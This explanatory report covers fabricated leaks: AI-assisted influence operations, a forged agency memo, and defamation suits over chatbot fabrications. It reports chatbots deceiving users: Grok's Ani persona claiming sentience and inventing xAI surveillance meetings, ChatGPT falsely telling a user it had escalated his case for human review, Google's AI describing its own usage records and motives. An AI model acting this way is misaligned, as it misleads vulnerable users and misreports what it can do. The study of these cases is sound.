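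In March 2025, soon after the rumours about DeepSeek's shareholders, another rumour spread that the company would release its next model, R2, on 17 March. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Officially Denies the Claim that ‘R2 Will Be Released’* reports that an official DeepSeek account told user groups, "The release of R2 is fake news." This could mean that the date was false or that no release was coming at all. The date was plausible because Reuters had already reported, from three informed sources, that DeepSeek wanted to release R2 sooner than its original target of May. Nobody has shown that a chatbot invented the date, and anyone who had read the Reuters story could have made it up. Nobody has reported a loss from the rumour either. It was easy to check by waiting until 17 March, which passed without a release of R2.

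## Forged government documents and invented state secrets

A false claim about a government secret can last much longer than a rumour about a product launch, because the truth may stay classified for decades and the officials who know it may refuse to comment. The best-documented recent case is a Russian operation in Latin America, whose forgeries included an order to schools and supposed revelations by insiders.

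### The Russian operation in Latin America

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, a report on two covert influence operations, which are attempts to sway public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them. OpenAI had banned both operations' accounts from ChatGPT. One operation was Iranian. The operators of the other appeared to be in Russia, where OpenAI does not allow access to its models, and they used virtual private networks to hide their location. OpenAI called their operation "Dark Clark" after Mia Clark, an invented person who supposedly led a body called the Social Research Center.

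The centre described itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and on India's relations with the region, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). Its local staff apparently did not know they were working for Russians. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that the operators hired these researchers and paid their salaries under Clark's name. OpenAI found more than 60 articles that the centre had published, many of them original research.

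The operators also used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and to write scripts for fake recordings, some of which circulated online. In the clearest example of a fabricated leak, during anti-government protests in Bolivia in May 2026, the operators released a recording of a supposed employee of the state water company, who said the government was about to declare a state of emergency and shut off the water to La Paz. The Bolivian government officially denied the claim, as Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*.

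In Ecuador the operators spread fake recordings of the Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians, as well as a false story about a covert programme. In March the fact-checking outlet Lupa Media reported on a TikTok video claiming that Ecuador's government was using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine. Media organisations and officials in several countries published fact-checks and denials that seemed to respond to the operation's claims.

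The forgery that spread furthest imitated a routine official instruction rather than a leaked secret. The operators said that in May they had emailed schools in Lima from an address that appeared to belong to the regional education authority. The email told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) found a Peruvian news report that one such event had taken place. A Polish outlet then covered it, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country.

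Much of this account depends on reports that the operators wrote for their own bosses with ChatGPT's help, and they had reason to exaggerate. OpenAI found that they had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with. The press articles, the politician's reaction and the official denials are public, but it is less certain that the operators helped cause them. The operators also took credit for a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought expensive Cartier collars for his dogs. Others had already linked that story to Politology, a Russian network that grew out of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin's operations. OpenAI could not determine whether the operators belonged to Politology or had only taken credit for its successes.

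The operators used ChatGPT mainly for paperwork. In most cases OpenAI did not see them using its models to make campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that using AI as a shortcut had helped get the operators caught. Like Woolcott, they could probably have written the forgeries without a chatbot.

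### How far such operations reach

OpenAI rated the Russian operation 5 out of 6 on the Breakout Scale, its highest rating so far. Ben Nimmo, an investigator who later joined OpenAI, published the scale in 2020. It classifies an operation by the furthest point its material has reached, such as a second platform, a newspaper or a politician's speech.

| Category | Furthest point reached | Example from OpenAI's reports |
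|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, with no spread beyond the original audience | False claims that someone had compromised ChatGPT users' data |
| 2 | Several platforms, with little sign that real people passed the material on | "Stop News", a set of fake news outlets aimed at Africa and the UK |
| 3 | Several platforms, with some uptake by real communities | The International Burke Institute, a fake research body |
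| 4 | Established media outside social networks | Iranian articles under seven invented bylines |
| 5 | Prominent public figures | Dark Clark |
| 6 | A change in policy or a call for violence | None |

Dark Clark received its 5 because a political figure responded publicly to the school event, so the rating is poor evidence about fabricated leaks. The La Paz recording did draw an official denial, which Johnson treats as a sign that a story has become too big for the authorities to ignore. But a government facing protests might hurry to deny a threat to a city's water supply after only a few people had heard it.

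Most operations OpenAI tracks rate no higher than 2. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) gives unusually full figures for one of them. In August 2025 the operation's main X account had 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. Its TikTok videos averaged 105 likes. Its 50 YouTube videos had about 255,000 views in total, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had re-shared them or any news outlet had cited them.

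These ratings depend on what investigators know at the time. OpenAI first put Stop News in Category 3 because several British websites seemed to have agreed to carry its material. VIGINUM, a French government agency that investigates foreign interference online, and other researchers then showed that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws to add content without the site owners' knowledge, so OpenAI lowered the rating to 2.

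An operation can also look impressive and still reach few people. The Burke Institute's website had research papers, its own index of national sovereignty and a list of affiliated experts, at least three of whom had never heard of it. Brandt's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes its reach as modest, and OpenAI placed it at the low end of Category 3.

The Iranian operation did better by getting into real publications. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish articles about the war between the United States and Iran and to write to editors under false names. OpenAI found almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly two million followers on Facebook. Follower counts don't measure how many people read an article, and Johnson notes that the articles often drew few comments or reactions. The operators' batches of social media comments rated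 only a 2.

OpenAI's reports on 30 operations suggest that those placing material in established media tend to reach further than those relying on fake accounts. This is partly true by definition, since operations score a 4 on the scale for reaching such media. But it fits with OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), which describes AI-written posts from a single batch, some of which received tens of thousands of views and others almost none. The main difference seemed to be the popularity of the account that posted them. If so, reaching an audience is harder for a forger than producing a convincing document.

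OpenAI can count only the operations that used its models and that it caught, so this record may leave out the most careful ones. It also leaves out forgers without government backing. The fake delivery-app whistleblower needed only one Reddit account, and that hoax would probably rate at least a 4, since some news outlets lent it credibility.

### A fake memo and forged court papers

On 17 November 2026 an X user posted an image of what looked like an internal memo from the Chicago office of Homeland Security Investigations, a US law enforcement agency. According to the memo, Apple's iOS 27 update had switched on a feature that recorded conversations around every iPhone and iPad and sent transcripts to Apple for advertising. The memo included instructions for staff on turning the feature off. Apple had an outage the same day, which may have made people readier to believe something was wrong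 with its devices.

The memo closely fits the definition of a fabricated leak because it appeared to show what an agency had privately told its own staff. It also mentioned a real Apple feature, Live Listen, which lets someone with hearing difficulties use an iPhone as a microphone for their earphones or hearing aids.

The fact-checking site Lead Stories (2026) ran the image through four detectors, and all pointed to AI. Three gave estimates, with one showing a 98% likelihood of AI content and another a 1% chance that the image was authentic. The fourth looked for a hidden watermark and reported that the image was "made or edited with OpenAI". As with the Uber Eats badge, the watermark is the strongest evidence, though it does not rule out an edited picture of a real document. Lead Stories asked the Department of Homeland Security and Apple for comment, and neither had replied when it published.

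Apple could say whether its software sent recordings to the company, and independent engineers could test its answer. Only the department could say whether it had sent the memo. Even a genuine memo might have contained a false claim, because an agency can be wrong about how a phone works.

Forged court papers are easier to check. In February 2026 OpenAI said it had banned the ChatGPT account of a person associated with Chinese law enforcement, who had used the chatbot to edit status reports on a large campaign against critics of the Chinese government. The reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and dozens of tactics, including forging documents and impersonating US officials. Particle.news' *OpenAI Details Chinese State-Linked AI Operation Targeting Dissidents and Foreign Officials* adds that the forgeries included fake US county court papers, meant to force posts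 to be taken down.

A court order to take down a post is not normally secret, so a platform that receives one can ask the court whether it exists. The forger depends on the platform not checking. Nothing in OpenAI's summary indicates that ChatGPT made the court papers, and the person's own status reports are again the main evidence, though OpenAI did find online activity consistent with some of the tactics. The same report has a clearer example of an official-looking forgery made with OpenAI's models, a New York State Bar Association membership card. Scammers posing as lawyers used such cards to win the trust of people who had already lost money to fraud.

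### Invented secrets about classified programmes

Few AI-made leaks about classified programmes have been documented. One of the nearest cases followed the March 2024 attack by gunmen on the Crocus City Hall concert venue near Moscow. According to the AI Incident Database, a public register of harm involving AI, Russian state television aired a fabricated video in which senior Ukrainian security officials seemed to admit a role in the attack. Its makers reportedly combined footage from recent interviews with AI-generated audio. The video presented an invented state secret as a confession, and it did not describe a classified programme.

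A case that fits the subject better involved no known use of AI. In the spring of 2023, photographs of real classified Pentagon documents about the war in Ukraine spread from a Discord chat group to other platforms. Someone altered one slide to show fewer Russian deaths and more Ukrainian ones, and pro-Russian channels circulated the new version. People could identify the forgery because the unaltered photograph was also online. Outsiders would have struggled to detect it from the altered slide alone, because the format, the markings and most of the contents were genuine.

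It would be especially hard to document cases in which a chatbot invents a classified programme without being asked to make one up. The user cannot check the answer, and an official who recognises it as false has good reason to say nothing. The small number of known cases is therefore weak evidence that such inventions are rare.

### Why agencies neither confirm nor deny

Americans call a refusal to confirm or deny a "Glomar response", after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship that the CIA used in 1974 to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. When a journalist asked for records of the agency's efforts to keep the story out of the press, the CIA replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that any existed. The resulting case, *Phillippi v. CIA* (1976), established that an agency may give this answer if it can justify doing so to a court.

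An agency that denies false claims gives away information about true ones, so the policy has a purpose even when a claim is plainly false and refusing to deny it looks stubborn. Suppose that 20 claims about secret programmes are circulating, of which 2 are true and 18 are false. A reader who cannot tell them apart should give each a 10% chance of being true. The agency then denies 16 of the false claims. It says nothing about the 2 true ones, which it must protect, or about the other 2 false ones, which it has not noticed. Half of the 4 claims left without a denial are true, so the reader should now give each of them a 50% chance, even though the agency has said nothing about its real programmes.

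In general, if the agency never denies a true claim:

chance that an undenied claim is true = *t* ÷ (*t* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *d*))

Here *t* is the share of all claims that are true and *d* is the share of false claims that the agency denies. If *d* is 0, silence reveals nothing and the answer is *t*. If *d* is 1, every claim the agency doesn't deny must be true. Denying more of the false claims therefore exposes more of the agency's secrets.

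The agency could avoid this by also denying the true claims, but then few people would believe its denials once anyone caught it lying. If it consistently refuses to comment, it protects the secrets without lying, but people who see the 18 false claims are left with a 10% chance that each is true, when a trusted denial could have brought that chance close to zero. Forgers therefore have a reason to choose subjects on which officials never comment.

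Chatbots could make selective denials even riskier. Someone who wanted to learn about a real programme could have a chatbot write hundreds of plausible guesses, publish them and see which ones the agency did not deny. There is no known example of this, and it would fail against an agency that stuck to its policy. It would work best against officials who answered only the most embarrassing inventions.

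Denying only that a document is authentic doesn't solve the problem. If Homeland Security disowned every forged memo and stayed silent about real ones, its silence would again reveal which were real. The risk is small, however, when there is little to protect. Bolivia's government could deny a plan to cut off La Paz's water without endangering a secret, provided it never intended to do so. Residents also had some reason to believe the denial, because a water cutoff would have proved it false within days.

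### The liar's dividend

The liar's dividend is the advantage that fakes give to people who want to dismiss a true leak as false. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron introduced the term in *Deep Fakes* (2019). They argued that as the public learns how easily people can forge recordings, someone caught on a real one will find it easier to escape blame by calling it a fake.

Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the idea in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), using five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants saw a report, in text or on video, of something a real politician had actually done or said. The researchers then varied the politician's supposed response. In some versions the politician falsely called the story misinformation and either stressed how hard it had become to know what was true or blamed opponents to rally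 supporters. Other participants saw an apology or no response.

Both kinds of false claim increased support for the politician across party groups, and they worked better than apologising or staying silent. They helped against written reports but were largely ineffective against video. They did not reduce people's general trust in the media.

These results suggest that leaked memos and emails are the easiest leaks to dismiss, because they are written evidence. Video may offer less protection now, since the experiments took place before convincing AI-made video was cheap and familiar. The experiments also measured opinions of a politician right after a single statement, with no published rebuttal. A reporter who could prove that a document was real might remove much of the dividend.

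*Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), an earlier paper by Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick, examined the uncertainty that the dividend depends on. In their experiment, 2,005 people in Britain watched one of three versions of a video in which Barack Obama appeared to insult Donald Trump. Only one version revealed that an actor had supplied the voice. About one participant in six believed the insult was real, and about a third were unsure. Those who were unsure tended to trust news on social media less. A fake can therefore help a liar even when few people believe it, because it gives many more people a reason to doubt later recordings.

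An agency that strictly refuses to confirm or deny leaks cannot openly benefit from calling one fake, because that would be a denial. Its political allies can call the leak fake on its behalf, and the agency need not contradict them.

Bolivia has been the subject of both true and false leaks. Forbidden Stories' *Inside the Propaganda Unit Sent by Russia to Help the Bolivian President* draws on internal documents from the Politology network, which its members call "the Company". According to the investigation, the network sent seven operatives to La Paz in July 2024 to support the government of Luis Arce. Less than two years later, the Dark Clark operators released their false recording about the water supply. A Bolivian who has learned that the recording was false might reasonably doubt the documents too, and anyone the documents embarrass can cite the recording as an example of a forged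 leak.

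## Grok's invented company records and the harm to a user

Bolivia's government could deny the recording about La Paz's water supply because the recording was public. When a chatbot makes up a secret in a private conversation, the organisation concerned may never hear about it, and the user may be the only person who could doubt it. In August 2025 Adam Hourican, a former civil servant in Northern Ireland, came to believe such a secret and feared for his life.

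### What happened to Adam Hourican

Hourican, who is in his 50s and lives alone, described the experience to the BBC, whose May 2026 investigation Hiru News republished. He had downloaded Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, out of curiosity. After his cat died in early August, he began spending up to five hours a day talking to Ani, a Grok character with a woman's voice, according to PC Gamer's *A Grok chatbot convinced someone it had become sentient*. He was very upset, and Ani seemed kind.

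Within days Ani told Hourican that it could feel and that xAI was watching them both. It claimed to have got into the company's meeting logs and described a meeting at which staff had discussed him, naming attendees from prominent executives to junior employees. Hourican looked the names up on Google, found that they belonged to real people, and took this as evidence that the story was true. Ani then named a real company in Northern Ireland that it said xAI had hired to watch him.

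Two events outside the conversation seemed to confirm the story. He filmed a large drone that hovered over his house for two weeks, and Ani said it belonged to the surveillance company. His phone also stopped accepting his passcode, for reasons he still can't explain. Late one night in mid-August, Ani told him that people were coming to silence him and shut Ani down. He went outside at three in the morning with a hammer and found the street empty.

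Some weeks later he read news stories about people with similar experiences, and he slowly stopped believing what Ani had told him. He had no history of delusions, mania or psychosis. It still troubles him that he could have hurt somebody.

Hourican recorded many of the conversations and gave the recordings to the BBC, so the account does not depend only on his memory. Grok almost certainly invented the meeting. There is no sign that it had any access to xAI's meeting logs, and Ani also told Hourican that it had become fully conscious and could develop a cure for cancer. xAI did not respond to the BBC, and nobody at the company has publicly confirmed that the meeting never happened.

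### Why checking the names strengthened his belief

Hourican checked the answer against another source, as people often advise chatbot users to do, but he could look up only the names, not the meeting. A model can learn the names of executives from news reports, and those of junior staff from research papers or professional profiles, without access to any company records.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how far such a check can mislead:

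odds after the check = odds before the check × (chance of real names if the meeting happened ÷ chance of real names if the chatbot invented it)

Suppose a user at first gives the story a 5% chance of being true, and assumes that an invented story would contain real names only one time in 20. Finding real names multiplies the odds by 20, which raises the chance to 51%. Finding that the surveillance firm is real multiplies the odds by 20 again, which raises the chance to about 95%.

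Now suppose that a chatbot's invented stories about a well-known company contain real names nine times in ten. Each check then multiplies the odds by only 1.11, and both together raise the chance from 5% to about 6%. These numbers are made up, but they show that the user can be misled by a single reasonable-looking assumption, that a made-up story would have made-up people in it.

### A story that nobody marked as fiction

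Ani is a character, so its users might expect some performance, but nothing showed Hourican where the performance stopped. Luke Nicholls, a social psychologist at the City University of New York, told the BBC that fiction usually puts its main character at the centre of events, and that a model trained on it can begin to treat a user's life "as if it's the plot of a novel". Secret meetings about the hero and hired teams of watchers are common in thrillers. That would explain why Ani produced those particular records, though nobody has published an examination of how this happened.

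The length of the conversation may have made this worse. Each reply has to fit the earlier conversation, up to a limit called the context window. The original ChatGPT could take in about 3,000 words, while some recent models can take in more than a million tokens. Once Ani had said that xAI was watching Hourican, later replies had to fit that claim. A surveillance firm and a meeting about him were both consistent with it, and when the drone appeared, the conversation already included a firm that could own it. If a user reports that the names are real, that adds what looks like independent confirmation to the conversation.

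Models also tend to go along with their users. Ani gave Hourican reasons for his fears, when a friend might have asked why an American AI company would bother to watch him.

### Allan Brooks and the reports that never existed

Invented company records can also falsely reassure a user. In 2025 ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, that he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics and that the world's technological infrastructure was in danger. The conversation ran to more than a million words over 300 hours. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Brooks stopped believing this after about three weeks, with help from a rival chatbot, Google's Gemini.

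Brooks then demanded that ChatGPT report itself to OpenAI. It replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI", and later that the conversation had been "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". Neither statement was true. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, read the whole transcript with Brooks's permission. According to Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, Adler explained that ChatGPT had no means of starting a human review and could not see whether OpenAI's automatic systems had flagged the conversation.

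Even Adler began to wonder whether OpenAI had added such a feature since he left, so he asked the company, which confirmed it had not. Brooks had no former colleagues at OpenAI to ask. An invented report like this is dangerous because a person in distress may stop looking for help once they believe someone has been alerted. Brooks did contact OpenAI's support staff several times and described the psychological harm. According to Adler, the replies were largely generic, and one explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him.

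Adler also ran the transcript through classifiers, programs that label text, which OpenAI had developed with MIT to detect this sort of behaviour. The classifiers marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as showing "unwavering agreement". The figure suggests that OpenAI had a tool that could have picked out this conversation, though it would help to know how often the classifiers apply that label to ordinary ones. OpenAI said the exchanges involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress. Brooks has since sued the company in Los Angeles, as Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint* (2025) sets out.

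Chatbots were inventing secrets about their makers well before either case. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot claimed to have spied on the company's developers through their webcams. *Bing Unbound* quotes it as writing, "I could turn them on and off, and adjust their settings." Axios' *Bing chatbot's freakouts show AI's wild side* (2023) noted that it almost certainly couldn't do this. Tangermann's *Bing AI Claims It Spied on Microsoft Employees Through Their Webcams* reports that editors at the Verge had prompted the claim by asking for a "juicy story". The editors were testing a new product and published the answer as a curiosity. Hourican was alone and grieving when he heard a similar kind of story about himself over two weeks.

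### How different models respond to a deluded user

Models differ widely in whether they build on a delusion or challenge it. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) compared how five models continued the same conversation. A researcher had created it by playing "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man, in a 116-turn exchange with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.0 Instant. Lee gradually becomes convinced that the world is a computer simulation and that he can edit it.

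The researchers then sent each model test messages from Lee, each preceded by none of the conversation, its first 50 turns or all of it. In these messages Lee proposes, for example, to stop taking his psychiatric medication, cut off his family or hide his beliefs from his psychiatrist. They sent twelve messages at all three lengths and four more only with the full conversation, which produced 200 responses.

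Raters scored 195 responses from 0 to 3 on several behaviours, without knowing which model had written each one. The risk score is the average for four of these behaviours: accepting the delusion as true, adding to it, advising Lee to act on it, and making misleading claims about AI, such as that the model is conscious. The safety score is the average for another four: challenging the delusion, showing concern, pointing to outside help, and calming the conversation.

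| Model | Risk | Safety | Effect of a longer conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | No significant change |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose from 0.90 to 2.08 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose from 0.77 to 2.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose from 1.96 to 2.47 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Safety rose, mostly within the first 50 turns |

The behaviour closest to what happened to Hourican is adding new delusional content, since Ani introduced the meeting and the surveillance firm. Grok averaged 2.08 on this, GPT-4o 1.44 and GPT-5.2 0.05. Flattery, which many people blame for these episodes, was low in all five models and was not associated with the other risky behaviours. A model could do harm without praising Lee, by treating Lee's belief as true and building on it.

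Grok was already at 1.65 with no earlier conversation, so a long build-up explains GPT-4o's failures better than Grok's. Grok seemed to respond to the genre of a message. When Lee described a malevolent figure in his mirror, it answered in the style of a ghost story and gave him a ritual to perform. In the reasoning it wrote before answering, Grok sometimes noted that the user appeared to be role-playing, but it never asked him whether he was.

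Gemini often tried to keep Lee safe without questioning the simulation. For instance, it urged him to stay on his medication because this would protect his ability to record glitches. Nicholls and his colleagues argue that such advice traps the user, since it works only as long as he accepts the model's version of the delusion. If Ani had told Hourican to stay indoors because the watchers were dangerous, he might have been safer that night, but he would still have believed in them.

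Claude typically broke off with a phrase such as "Lee, I need to pause here." It then dropped the persona it had inherited from the conversation, admitted its part in building the delusion and directed Lee to other people. GPT-5.2 quoted Lee's earlier statements back to him as warning signs. Nobody has tested whether either approach works on a real person experiencing such a delusion.

The BBC described Grok as the model most likely to lead to delusion. It had the worst scores, but the differences between Grok, Gemini and GPT-4o were not statistically significant. The researchers tested a version released in November 2025, three months after Hourican's conversations, and ran it without the Ani character. They used one fictional man with one main delusion, collected a single response for nearly every combination, and did not ask about company secrets. Their results are good evidence that developers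 can build models that resist delusions, but only indirect evidence about how Ani worked.

The problem persists in newer models. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested models on 589 conversation histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. On its four measures of delusional behaviour, Grok 4.20 had rates between 62% and 85%, and Claude Opus 4.7 between 12% and 52%. Longer histories made the models worse on average. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30% of the time, rising to 41% when the history included another 350 messages.

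### How common the harm is

These cases can't show how often chatbots harm people in this way. Counts range from a handful to hundreds of thousands because they measure different things. Nolan cites researchers who had found at least 17 reported cases of delusional spirals by October 2025. The Human Line Project, a support group that Brooks helped found according to Michigan Public (2026), had gathered 414 cases from 31 countries by the time of the BBC's report. People come to the group because something has gone wrong, so its numbers don't show what happens to the average user.

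OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of possible psychosis or mania, which would be 560,000 people out of 800 million. But some people have delusions whether or not they use a chatbot. If 0.07% of users would show such signs in a given week anyway, ChatGPT may not have caused any of these cases. Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* also quotes Adler's warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish findings that make them look good.

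Researchers have not yet established that chatbots cause psychosis, so *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) uses the term "AI-associated psychosis". In Hourican's case, Ani clearly supplied much of what he came to believe. His grief, the drone and the locked phone make it harder to know whether he would have become unwell without Ani. None of the counts records how many people heard invented secrets about a company, so it is unknown how common that harm is.

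### The people and the firm that Ani named

Ani's story also wronged the xAI employees it placed at the meeting and the firm it described as carrying out surveillance. Their reputations probably suffered little, because only one person heard the story at first and the BBC did not publish their names.

The physical danger to the people Ani named did not depend on the size of the audience. One frightened person who believes that a local firm is planning to kill him can do serious harm, and he can find the firm's address as easily as Hourican confirmed that it existed. Because investors had seen the article about iFlytek's handling of user data, the company could disown it within hours. The people Ani named presumably did not know about the conversation, so they could not respond to it. Strangers were also at risk. Hourican told the BBC that if a van had happened to be outside that night, he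 would have smashed its front window.

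## Who is liable when an AI system invents a damaging secret

The Northern Irish firm that Ani accused of surveillance could in principle sue xAI for defamation. For a defamation claim, a false statement has to reach only one person besides its target, and Adam Hourican heard this one. Courts in several countries have considered similar claims against AI companies. Most of these claims concern invented crimes and lawsuits, which are easier to disprove than an invented secret because real crimes and lawsuits usually leave a public record.

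### What a claimant has to prove

Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court lists five elements of defamation in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). The statement must be damaging to reputation, refer to the claimant and reach a third party, the third party must understand its damaging character, and the claimant must suffer injury. American law also requires fault. A private claimant must usually prove at least negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true.

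Trade libel protects a business's sales, even when its reputation is unharmed. The claimant generally has to prove that the statement was false, that the defendant knew this or was reckless about whether it was true, and that the statement caused a specific financial loss, such as losing an identifiable customer.

Many lawsuits over fabricated product leaks would fail under both rules. Bard's invented price of $2,499 for an imaginary graphics card did not damage Nvidia's reputation, whereas the article accusing iFlytek of illegally collecting data plainly damaged iFlytek's. If a chatbot invents a better model that is due in March, customers may put off buying the current one, and the manufacturer can lose sales without any damage to its reputation. To win, it would have to trace those lost sales to the chatbot's answer and prove that the AI company knew the answer was false or was reckless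 about whether it was true.

A false claim about a secret is also harder to disprove. In *Philadelphia Newspapers v. Hepps* (1986), the US Supreme Court held that a claimant suing a newspaper over a statement on a matter of public concern must prove that the statement was false. A company accused of hiding an internal safety report might therefore have to open its files to the other side and persuade an American jury that no such report exists. English law instead requires the defendant to prove that the statement was true.

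| Case | What the AI falsely stated | Position by late 2026 | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI*, Georgia | A radio host had embezzled from a gun-rights group | OpenAI won in May 2025 | None |
| *Starbuck v. Meta*, Delaware | An activist had joined the 2021 attack on the US Capitol | Settled in August 2025 | Terms not public |
| *Starbuck v. Google*, Delaware | The same activist had committed sexual assault and other crimes | The judge refused to dismiss the case in July 2026 | $15 million claimed |
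| *Wolf River Electric v. Google*, Minnesota | The state was suing a solar company | Back in state court since January 2026 | $110 million to $210 million in estimated losses |
| *Keene v. Google*, Illinois | An author was serving a life sentence for murder | Part of the case survived in September 2026 | At least $2.5 million claimed |
| *Campact v. xAI*, Hamburg | A campaign group received taxpayers' money | Interim injunction in September 2025 | No damages |
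| Two publishers v. Google, Munich | The publishers ran subscription scams | Interim injunction in May 2026, which Google said it would appeal | No damages |

### Wolf River Electric and the lawsuit that did not exist

Wolf River Electric sells and installs solar panels in Minnesota. On 2 September 2024 its employees found that Google's AI Overview was showing people a claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company. The attorney general had never sued Wolf River. According to Wolf River Electric's complaint in *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025), the summary cited "recent news reports" for the claim and contained accusations of high-pressure sales and hidden fees.

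The summary cited four sources, but none reported a lawsuit against Wolf River. A press release from the attorney general and a local news story described a real lawsuit against other solar companies and did not mention Wolf River. The other two sources were a customer review and a newspaper article about homeowners who had encountered hidden fees. The model probably combined the real case with the name of a company in the same trade. A reader who saw four links might reasonably have assumed that at least one supported the claim.

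The details changed depending on the question. One version dated the lawsuit to 2022 and another to 2024. A third listed Wolf River among lenders that the state had sued, although the company does not lend money. Google's search box also suggested "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" to people who typed only the company's name.

A Reddit user then repeated the claim in February 2025, and Wolf River says competitors used it to win customers. Some of Google's summaries also advised readers to complain to the attorney general, whose office was supposedly bringing the invented lawsuit, and the company says several customers did.

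Wolf River can identify specific lost sales, which is rare in cases about fabricated leaks. In March 2025 one customer cancelled a $39,680 contract, and another cancelled a $150,000 contract even though Wolf River's chief executive had told that customer the claims were false. A non-profit cancelled solar and lighting projects worth $174,044, and a prospective customer turned down a $26,400 proposal. The lost sales total about $390,000.

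The company claims far more than that. It told Google that it had lost $24.7 million in 2024, and later estimated its damages at $110 million to $210 million. The four sales are worth less than 2% of the 2024 figure and took place the following year, so Wolf River will need other evidence for most of its claim. A solar company can lose business for many reasons, and customers who leave don't always explain why.

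The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) considers the case much stronger than some earlier ones, because Wolf River appears not to be a public figure and to have evidence of financial loss. It also reports the latest ruling, in which Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent the case back to state court on 9 January 2026. Google had 30 days to move the case to federal court after learning how much was at stake. Wolf River's letter gave it that information in March, but Google did not move the case until June 2025. The ruling decided only which court would hear the dispute.

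Google acknowledged that mistakes can happen with new technology and said it had acted quickly to fix this one. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that a search on 11 November 2025 still produced the claim about a lawsuit.

Customers could have searched court records for this lawsuit, but they would have had no public record to check if Google's summary had invented a confidential investigation. Prosecutors often refuse to confirm or deny investigations, so Wolf River might not have been able to get even the attorney general to contradict the claim.

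### Robby Starbuck and the chatbot's confession

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Meta in 2025 after its chatbot falsely placed him at the Capitol attack. When they settled, Meta hired him as an adviser on its AI. He then sued Google over 22 statements from its AI products between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They included accusations of rape and claims that he had been convicted of assault and had shot a man in the leg. Four repeated the claim about the Capitol.

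Google asked Adams to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had not shown who received the statements, that Google had acted with actual malice, or that he had suffered damage. She rejected all three arguments. Her decision is weak evidence about who will win, because in Delaware a case can proceed at this stage if success is merely possible, and the judge has to assume that the claimant's factual allegations are true.

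The lawsuit itself relies on two answers that are probably fabricated leaks. To show that other people saw the statements, Starbuck cites an answer in which Google's AI said it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. To show malice, he cites another in which it described a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. The answers purport to disclose Google's usage records and its executives' motives, but nothing suggests that the model had access to either. They resemble ChatGPT's false assurance to Allan Brooks that it had reported their conversation to OpenAI.

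Google objected that Starbuck was accusing its AI of routinely making things up about him while asking the court to believe what the AI said about its own errors. Adams replied that she could not assume the AI had never told the truth, because she could not draw conclusions against Starbuck at this stage. She also declined to rule out that the model could examine its own programming. Both answers will probably carry much less weight after discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, because Google's engineers can then explain what the model could see.

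### Whether a disclaimer defeats the claim

Warnings helped OpenAI to win the *Walters* case. Frederick Riehl, a journalist who writes about guns, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real legal complaint. The summary described a case accusing Mark Walters of embezzlement, although the complaint did not concern him. Riehl had received a message that ChatGPT could not open his link, and OpenAI warned users about errors. He soon worked out that the story was false and never published it. Judge Tracie Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. According to PPC Land, she also ruled that a statement is not defamatory if its reader does not "subjectively believe it to be factual".

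The second part of that reasoning may not apply elsewhere. Adams pointed out that Delaware does not require proof that anyone believed the statement. Wolf River would probably meet Cason's test anyway, because its customers cancelled contracts.

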